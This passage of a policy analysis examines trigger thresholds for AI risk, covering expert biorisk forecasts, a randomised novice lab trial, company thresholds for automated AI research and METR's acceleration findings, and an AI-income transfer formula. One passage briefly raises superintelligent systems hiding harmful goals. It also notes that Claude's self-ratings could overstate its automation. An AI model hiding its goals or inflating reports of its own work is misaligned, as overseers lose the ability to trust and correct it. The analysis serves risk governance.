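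The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test. Conditional forecasts like this one estimate how much the risk rises when a model crosses a threshold, a figure that company safety policies usually leave out.

The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and stopped users from getting around safeguards, and the law required firms that sell made-to-order genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

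A government could use these figures to decide what the protections are worth. For an epidemic that would kill at least 100,000 people, cutting the annual chance from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year. The government can compare that benefit with the cost of screening even before anyone knows when AI will reach the level in question. The calculation is rough because it uses the median expert's figures. The average is a better guide to expected deaths, and a few experts with much higher estimates would raise it.

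### The virology test

The test in the survey was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that SecureBio, a nonprofit research group, wrote to test whether someone can work out why an experiment has gone wrong. About three dozen leading experts each answered some of the questions and averaged 22 per cent.

The published summary *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey in which most respondents thought that AI would not match a top team until after 2030. The study's organisers then worked with SecureBio to test existing models and found that o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had already reached that level. The typical forecast was therefore at least five years too late.

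By the experts' own figures, AI passing the test should have raised the estimated risk fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. The result should also have come as a surprise. An expert who gave both median answers must have thought that AI had at most a one in five chance of passing in time, because with any higher chance, the passing scenario alone would have pushed the overall risk above 0.3 per cent.

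That doesn't seem to have happened. A different group of 77 forecasters answered a similar question after August 2025, when o3's result was public, and their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. Their question was slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups may have held different views. Or the experts in the first survey may have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would also be far better than existing models at everything else. Once an existing model had passed, the result may have seemed less alarming.

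Conditional forecasts can go out of date when their conditions are met. A government that relies on one should ask the forecasters again at that point, before it commits to an expensive response.

### A trial with novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI gives beginners practical help in a laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the work of reconstructing a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this the largest and longest in-person trial of its kind.

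The organisers assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without a teacher in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifier refusals could not explain a poor result. The staff who judged the work didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 forecasters made predictions about the outcome before the results were out.

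| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The superforecasters came closest here, but in the 2022 tournament they had given lower probabilities than the specialists to the AI results that occurred. Both outcomes would make sense if superforecasters tend to expect less change than specialists do, which would make them more accurate only when little changes.

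A government that planned for 2030 because of the virology forecast would have been years late for the test score. It would also have been a mistake to treat that score as proof of practical help, because the trial did not find a connection between the two. Moving every forecast date earlier would correct the timing of the test score, but it would also lead governments to expect practical help even sooner.

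### What the trial could detect

The trial contradicts the median forecast. If AI had enabled 27 per cent of such novices to finish, the expected number of finishers among the 77 would have been about 21, and the chance of four or fewer would have been about one in a million.

The trial can't show that AI gave no help. So few people finished in either group that two more successes with AI would have put that group ahead. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to 2.6 times the rate without AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. They had based the number of participants on much higher expected success rates.

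The low sensitivity matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for such a trial before acting. In the earlier cost example, acting at once cost 20, and waiting for a timely test with 80 per cent sensitivity cost 11.2. With a sensitivity of 36 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, waiting would cost 20.8, slightly more than acting at once. With a sensitivity of 73 per cent and the same false alarm rate, it would cost about 10.5. Whether a trial is worth waiting for can therefore depend on the size of the effect it has to detect.

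Details of the trial suggest that AI helped a little. Participants with AI were more likely to complete 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked in the trial. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they had registered in advance.

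Participants' impressions were a poor guide to AI's effect. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

The trial did not closely resemble a real threat. It left out some of the hardest parts, because the organisers provided a laboratory and materials and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But participants also had only eight weeks and could not study at home. Many used the models badly, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. A determined person with more time might get more help from the same models.

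### Evidence from newer models

The trial's models are also old. Most were available by June 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, conclude that wrong advice from the models explains part of the poor result, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

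If novices in the trial failed only because they lacked practical skill, better models might not help them much, but if misleading advice from the models contributed, the obstacle shrinks as models improve. The reanalysis doesn't establish how much it would shrink, because nobody knows whether the misled participants would have succeeded with correct advice.

Other studies find more benefit, mostly on work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with little training in biology could perform at or above expert level with AI. On the virology test, the Hindustan Times article reports that novices with AI averaged 28 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for experts. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. This gap suggests that novices fail to use much of the models' capabilities, though they may have used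 different models from those tested alone.

The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute also said that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. The reported statement gives no success rate for a group without AI, so it does not necessarily contradict Active Site's trial. Five people in that trial succeeded with the internet alone, so some novices using AI would be expected to succeed even if AI made no difference.

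In a newer Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested planning only, with no laboratory work. They defined in advance what would count as a material improvement over public tools such as search engines. Experts then graded plans without knowing whether the people who wrote them had a model's help. The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological threats, not biological ones.

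Setting the standard beforehand is a strength because it stops a company from deciding what counts as dangerous after seeing the results. But a company was still testing its own model, and a written plan, like a test score, is an indirect measure of ability. There is still little laboratory evidence about 2026 models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial with them.

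### From a trial result to a trigger

Parry and colleagues also had their forecasters estimate the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, given different possible results from a 2026 repeat of the trial.

| Share of the AI group completing the core tasks | Median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A government can use these answers to turn a level of risk it won't accept into a trigger. Suppose it decides that protections must be in place if the annual risk exceeds 0.5 per cent. If the risk rises steadily between the first two rows, it reaches 0.5 per cent when 15 per cent of the AI group succeed. In a trial of the same size, that is about 12 of 77 people.

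The number is less exact than it looks. If 12 of 77 people succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be from 9 to 25 per cent, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates for 2028 ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. A cautious government would set its trigger below 12 people and would want to know why the most worried forecasters gave such high estimates.

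The result of the 2025 trial changed some forecasters' estimates of the risk. Of the 65 who answered again after learning it, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial result, so the result may not be the only cause.

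The forecasters also became much more cautious about AI's future usefulness in the laboratory. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. Progress may be faster than that, because they made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how often bad advice had held participants back, and because expert panels have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. But most of those underestimates were of test scores, and the only forecast of laboratory success that anyone has checked was too high.

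A trigger based on trials also responds slowly. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers says that four new leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. The organiser argues that cost is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such studies, and proposes at least two trials a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between.

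Even with a two-month trial starting every six months, a model could cross the threshold just after one trial began, and the next trial would not finish until eight months later. If ability in biology doubled every seven months, it would more than double in that time, and if it doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow almost fivefold. Nobody has shown that the practical help models give in a laboratory grows at either rate, but a safety margin has to allow for the possibility.

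The organiser therefore separates the date when a company should start building safeguards from the date when they must work reliably. Safeguards can take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to find danger will start too late. The virology test could serve as the signal to start building, because it gives a quick answer and a false alarm would only mean doing some engineering work early. A trial could then inform more consequential decisions, such as whether to withhold a model or restrict it for legitimate scientists.

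This arrangement works only for models that a company can still control after release. If a trial reveals a danger in a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can tighten its safeguards. But a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so it has to run the trial first.

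## Thresholds for automated AI research

A model that helps people do AI research can make the next model arrive sooner, unlike one that helps them do biology. If it does, every later danger also comes sooner, and people have less time to prepare than they expected. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written thresholds for this ability, and in November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its own.

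### How AI could shorten the time left to respond

Much of AI research is slow, repetitive work, such as adjusting settings, running tests and comparing results. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes what might follow if AI systems could do this research as well as the best people. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, thinks that fewer than a hundred top researchers are behind the field's biggest innovations. A company whose AI systems were equally good could run thousands or millions of copies. Each generation of systems could then help design the next, a loop that people in the field call an intelligence explosion. Research based on interviews with AI researchers suggests progress would become two to 20 times as fast, while Davidson thinks capabilities could increase a thousandfold within a year.

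Even modest acceleration can make a response late. Suppose a danger is 24 months away at today's pace of progress, and the response takes 12 months to prepare. If the pace doubles now and stays there, the danger arrives in 12 months, just as the response is ready. If the pace doubles again halfway to the danger, the danger arrives in nine months and the response is three months late. The lead-time formula doesn't account for this because it assumes a constant doubling time.

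AI may also speed up parts of the response, such as writing safety tests. It won't do much to speed up a Senate vote or the construction of a secure data centre.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic count as automated research

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, apparently the latest, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

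A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI would accept either of two indicators as evidence. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The "lagging indicator" is a model producing a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024.

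Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also gives two ways to meet its threshold. One is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The other is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the rate they would without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

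Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by nine, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity is a weaker condition, since twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

| Threshold | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a capable engineer | Strong security controls |
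| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a fivefold pace for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Anthropic | Models could replace the research staff, or progress has doubled because of AI | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review |

Anthropic's twofold test and OpenAI's fivefold test, which critics contrast, measure the pace of AI progress against different baselines. OpenAI uses the pace in 2024. Anthropic uses both the pace it would expect without AI's help and the fastest pace it has observed without that help over at least three model generations.

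The responses differ even more. OpenAI must halt development at its Critical threshold, while Anthropic can carry out most of its plan as development continues and must delay a model only in circumstances that depend on its competitors. A company can accept an early trigger more easily when the response is less burdensome.

### Whether several months is too long

The critics mainly object that OpenAI's fivefold test would take effect too late. If "several months" means six, a company working at five times the 2024 pace would make 30 months of progress before it had to stop. Even at METR's older doubling time of seven months, that much progress would multiply the time horizon by about 20.

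This calculation assumes that the pace jumps from normal to fivefold and stays there. If it instead climbed steadily over a year, the climb would add another 36 months' worth of progress before the six-month count began. If "several" meant three months, the delay at the fivefold pace would allow 15 months' worth of progress instead of 30. The calculation also assumes that nothing else makes OpenAI act sooner, although the leading indicator or the company's own judgement could.

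Waiting for some confirmation makes sense because a single model can arrive early through a lucky idea or a change in the release schedule, and halting development over a fluke would be expensive. OpenAI also intends the High threshold as an earlier milestone, by which it expects to have made significant progress on safety research and security, but it attaches only security controls to that threshold. OpenAI could reduce the delay by starting work on the missing Critical safeguards after one unusually fast generation and halting development only after a sustained acceleration.

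A lower multiple doesn't solve the problem by itself. If Anthropic needed a full year of data to confirm that progress had doubled, it would have made 24 months' worth of progress at the earlier rate, almost as much as in the fivefold case. Its policy avoids some of this delay by letting the company act on an expected doubling, which makes the threshold partly a forecast.

OpenAI has responded to a possible threshold crossing before it was certain. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said this had made its work on monitoring and containing models during training more urgent. However, that evidence concerned one model's abilities, and a change in the pace of research is harder to detect early.

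### How Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's threshold has already been tested. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that its argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

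In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

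METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

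METR said the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic declared the same month that it had crossed the threshold.

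METR estimates that the faster pace began about 13 months before that declaration, and that Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress in the meantime. Part of the delay is excusable, because nobody could have established a new trend from the first model or two. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so Anthropic may not have met the whole condition then. Still, Anthropic's own rule let it act on an expected doubling, and it recognised the doubling about a year after the pace changed.

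Outsiders can't easily check the result either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He argued, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

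Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only once the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold. The requirement therefore can't correct the error if the company wrongly places a model below the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review earlier, and METR's investigation shows that a company can also invite one.

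### Why the measurements disagree

The usual alternative to measuring a company's pace is to test its models. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

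Some critics of OpenAI's rule would use this indicator instead and halt development when the horizon reaches two months of human work, or about 330 working hours. At the current doubling time, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to that level in about 13 months. Such a rule is much clearer than "several months" of faster progress, and an outside organisation can apply it.

But long horizons are hard to measure. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, an evaluator has to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work. Before METR added harder tasks, it could say only that one Anthropic model had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours (Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a horizon takes more than 13 months to grow from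 5 to 66 hours, which is as long as the warning the two-month rule would give. The new tasks should narrow such ranges until models become too capable for those tasks as well.

Tests with checkable answers also leave out much research. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models to improve because a computer can check the answers.

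Horizons look shorter inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents' success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs and 35 per cent at launching them.

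Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's figures support him on current ability, since agents succeed about half the time on internal tasks roughly a tenth as long as METR's 27-hour horizon. The growth in those figures is less reassuring, because agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of work they could handle at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. If internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, a trigger based on them would be reached about a year later than the same trigger based on METR's tests.

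### Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

To get these figures, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic divided the company's model research into 378 task categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Anthropic's own models then rated how far AI had automated each category. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check whether Claude overstated how much it had automated.

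The 26 per cent is the share of work Claude does, not a measure of speed. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would finish its work only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is higher partly because AI also helps people with the work they still lead, and METR was told that most of the acceleration came from this help. Employees using the best internal model gave an even higher figure, putting their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

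The figures are also a poor basis for choosing a date. If the February share was 1 per cent, a straight line through the two points reaches 90 per cent near the end of 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is common when people adopt a new technology, reaches that level in about February 2027. A rule that took effect when Claude led, say, half of the work would still depend on Claude's ratings, but not on which curve is right.

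### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The rate of AI progress can double without continuing to increase. A company might automate the easiest research tasks, progress quickly for a few years and then slow down as new ideas become harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when acceleration would sustain itself even if a company gained no more chips or human researchers.

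The model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks very quickly but then has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power across more tasks and gains no additional research labour.

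Each kind of progress therefore has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios, both of which must exceed 1:

efficiency return = g_E / g_R

capability return = (k × s × g_H) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_E, g_R and g_H are the yearly growth rates of efficiency, research staff and the time horizon. The parameter s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software instead of more computing power. The parameter k reflects how much of the research consists of long tasks, and σ reflects how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others.

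Tadepalli's central estimates of the continuous growth rates g_E and g_R are 0.92 and 0.86. At these rates, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power can do grows about 2.5-fold each year, while staff grows about 2.4-fold. The efficiency return is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07, so efficiency is barely growing fast enough. The capability return is much higher, at 3.45.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them, only the return for capability did in 37 per cent, only the return for efficiency did in 7 per cent, and neither did in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on noisy historical data and on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

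The more useful result is a condition people could monitor: whether efficiency grows faster than the research effort behind it. If staff keeps growing at Tadepalli's estimated rate, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance would have to fall by more than 58 per cent a year to meet this condition. The central estimate for the annual fall is 60 per cent, but the plausible range is 34 to 87 per cent. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration sustains itself, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

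The time horizon hardly matters in this model. METR's new doubling time would raise the capability return from 3.45 to about 4.1, but efficiency would still be the limit. Outsiders have to infer efficiency partly from the prices of openly available models. According to thezvi, Anthropic showed METR its historical data on the efficiency of running models, so at least one company could probably calculate the ratio far better than the public can.

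The model has large gaps. It leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow progress even if AI supplied unlimited labour. It also leaves out the possibility that AI could judge which research to pursue better than any human, or do all the research itself. A government could use the efficiency condition as a warning sign, but would be unwise to treat a ratio below 1 as proof of safety.

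### Redirecting research after a threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American policy group, has proposed a threshold rule for governments in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. The rule would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies exceeded that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

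Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they favour preparations that would be worthwhile even if automated research had little effect. They want any intervention to target only serious and irreversible harms, without slowing the use of existing AI or penalising cautious companies and countries. They also worry that a new regulator could concentrate power in a few companies.

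Redirecting research costs less than halting it, because staff and computers stay in use. In Tadepalli's model, though, it might only delay a self-sustaining acceleration, because moving half of all research effort elsewhere would slow progress without changing either ratio. To prevent the acceleration, companies would have to hold back the work that improves efficiency. Tadepalli calculates that lowering the efficiency return by about 6 per cent would be enough on the central estimates. But better efficiency also makes AI cheaper for ordinary users, so holding it back could conflict with the aim of spreading AI's benefits.

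The proposal also depends on information that companies mostly keep to themselves. Fist and colleagues would legally require companies to disclose information about risk management and incidents, but would leave disclosure about the science of AI progress voluntary. Companies would probably not have to disclose efficiency data, which Tadepalli considers the most important figure. OpenAI goes further and says governments should require AI companies to track and publish indicators of self-improvement. Reporting confidentially to the government could address much of McCandlish's concern about helping competitors.

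### Slowing now or leaving companies alone

Those who want to slow down immediately think any threshold will come too late. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that companies need extra time while models are near human level to test the models' behaviour and improve methods for controlling it. Without that time, he thinks companies will more likely than not build superintelligent systems that have harmful goals and can hide them. METR's findings give this argument some support. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though with little confidence, and Anthropic took about a year to recognise its own acceleration.

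Others think governments should not intervene. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for companies to slow down, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump both rejected it. The evidence against intervening is that AI still struggles with much real research, people remain central to it, and the acceleration fails to sustain itself in about half of Tadepalli's draws. If the acceleration would not sustain itself anyway, a slowdown would delay useful products for no benefit. A slowdown in one country might also mainly help its rivals.

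These are better reasons for setting a threshold carefully than for having none, since a threshold that nobody reaches requires little beyond measurement. Sceptics can fairly object to a trigger as low as a doubling of progress. Anthropic has met it while people still lead most of its research, so a sceptic who had accepted it expecting it never to take effect would have been wrong within months. Evidence that acceleration was sustaining itself would be a better trigger for redirecting research, with the doubling as a signal to prepare.

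Anyone who wants to slow AI by law also faces a long response time. Wiblin notes that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. Wiblin expects that much support only after another shocking incident, and advises people to draft the legislation now so it is ready. The incident would then be the trigger, although nobody would have defined it in advance and it might do great harm. Congress could avoid waiting for an incident by first passing a law with a measured threshold.

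## A threshold for sharing the income from AI

Lawmakers could also decide in advance what to do with the income from AI. If AI takes over much of the work that people are now paid for, more of a country's income will go to the owners of machines and software, and a government may want to share some of it with everyone. Nobody can say when AI will generate enough income for this, but Nayebi calculates how productive it would have to be.

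### Building the formula

The formula starts with the size of the transfer, b, as a share of GDP. Nayebi uses $12,000 a year for every American adult, about 11 per cent of GDP. This figure is a benchmark rather than a recommendation, and the same money could instead pay for tax credits, wage supplements or public services.

A government collects only part of what AI earns for its owners. Some of that income goes on computing, energy, safety and compliance, and c is the share these costs take. The public gets a share Θ of the rest through taxes, state ownership or licence fees. In the central case for the United States, costs take 60 per cent and the public gets 14.5 per cent of what remains, a figure based on the effective rate of federal corporate income tax. Each dollar of AI income therefore brings in 0.40 × 0.145, or 5.8 cents. To pay for the transfer, AI income has to reach a share of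 GDP equal to

R = b / (Θ × (1 − c)).

The other terms link that income to AI's productivity. The indicator, γ, is AI's productivity relative to pre-AI automation on the tasks that machines can do. The share of tasks that machines can do, α, is fixed at 42 per cent. The capital-output ratio, κ, is about 3.3, meaning there is about $3.30 of machines, software and other capital for each dollar of annual output. General productivity, A, is 1.07 times its 2017 level.

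The substitutability of tasks, σ, measures how easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another. Nayebi uses 0.66, from studies of American capital and labour. A value below 1 means that tasks need each other. A hospital with perfect automated billing still needs nurses, so work that machines can't do keeps its value. In Nayebi's model, AI income as a share of GDP is then

R = (γ × α)^(1/σ) / (A × κ)^((1−σ)/σ).

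Setting the two expressions for R equal and solving for γ gives the threshold. With the terms regrouped, it is

γ* = [(A × κ)^(1−σ) / α] × [b / (Θ × (1 − c))]^σ.

If machines can do twice as many tasks, the threshold halves. A larger transfer or higher costs raise it, and a larger public share lowers it, though less than proportionally because σ is below 1. A higher capital-output ratio also raises it, because when tasks are complements, adding machines reduces the share of income that machines earn.

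### The result for the United States

With the American figures, the first bracket comes to about 3.65. The second is 0.11 / 0.058, or 1.90, which becomes 1.53 when raised to the power 0.66. Multiplying 3.65 by 1.53 gives 5.6, so AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as the baseline.

If the public share rises to 33 per cent and nothing else changes, the threshold is multiplied by (0.145/0.33)^0.66, or 0.58, which lowers it to 3.2.

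Costs are the most uncertain input. Nayebi based the 60 per cent figure on outside estimates of OpenAI's finances, which may be a poor guide to costs at a hospital or a factory. If costs are between 50 and 75 per cent, the threshold is between 4.8 and 7.6 at the current public share, and between 2.8 and 4.4 at 33 per cent. A smaller transfer of 5 per cent of GDP would lower the central thresholds to 3.3 and 1.9.

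### What moves the threshold

A forecast that AI could fund the transfer by 2035 would include an unstated assumption about taxes. The formula makes that assumption explicit, and Nayebi uses several countries' tax rates to show how much it matters.

| Public share of AI income | Based on | Productivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | United Arab Emirates, federal corporate tax | 7.7 |
| 14.5% | United States, effective federal corporate tax | 5.6 |
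| 20.6% | Sweden, corporate tax | 4.4 |
| 29.7% | Japan, effective rate for large companies | 3.5 |
| 33% | Nayebi's benchmark | 3.2 |
| 100% | Full public ownership | 1.6 |

Raising the American share to 33 per cent has the same effect as about 0.8 of a doubling in AI's productivity. If productivity doubles every two years, the reform makes the transfer possible about 19 months sooner, and if it doubles every five years, almost four years sooner. A government can see that the reform helps without knowing which doubling rate is right.

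The early increases lower the threshold most. Going from 14.5 to 33 per cent lowers it by 2.3, while going from 33 per cent to full public ownership lowers it by only another 1.7.

Tax rates only roughly indicate the public share, because governments can also own assets. Abu Dhabi has large state investment funds even though taxes in the Emirates are low, and Singapore's government is allowed to spend up to half the expected long-run return on its invested reserves.

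Competition policy affects the threshold too. When a few companies dominate a market, they earn extra profits that a government can tax. On Nayebi's assumptions about demand, a market of four equal firms would lower the American threshold from 5.6 to about 5.1. Nayebi doesn't recommend monopoly, which can trap customers and keep out rivals. But a government that breaks up large AI companies will need another way to collect the money.

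If AI is highly productive but the public share is low, Nayebi would have the government work on disclosure and tax enforcement. If AI makes workers more productive but earns modest profits, training and wage bargaining matter more.

### Where the formula breaks down

The headline figure of 5.6 has a serious problem because, at the current public share, AI income would have to equal 190 per cent of GDP to fund the transfer. This is impossible, since AI income is part of GDP. In Nayebi's equations, AI income equals the whole of GDP once productivity reaches 3.65, so at the current share it could not fund the transfer at any level of productivity. With costs at 60 per cent, the transfer is possible only if the public share is at least 27.5 per cent.

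The 33 per cent case barely passes this test, because AI income would have to be 83 per cent of GDP, leaving 17 per cent for wages. A transfer of 5 per cent of GDP looks more realistic, since it would need AI income of only 38 per cent of GDP. These corrections strengthen Nayebi's argument that institutions matter, because they show that if the public share is low enough, better AI can't make up for it.

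In Nayebi's production function, doubling the productivity term γ from its baseline while capital and labour stay the same makes GDP fall by more than a third. Raising γ increases the weight of automated tasks in the economy without increasing what the same machines can produce, and when tasks depend on each other, this spreads the machines more thinly. So γ works better as an index of how much income goes to machines than as a measure of what they can do, and putting a measured productivity gain straight into the formula would be misleading.

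Measuring the gain would be hard. Nayebi would track the quality and quantity of AI's work on a fixed set of tasks in each sector, using time horizons only as a leading indicator. Estimating the public share requires separating AI income from other income. When a bank uses AI to approve loans, its accounts don't show how much of the profit came from the AI.

Nayebi also holds the set of tasks fixed as a stress test. If machines could do 60 per cent of tasks instead of 42, the threshold would fall from 5.6 to 3.9. If people found many new kinds of work that machines couldn't do, the threshold would rise, but fewer people would need the transfer.

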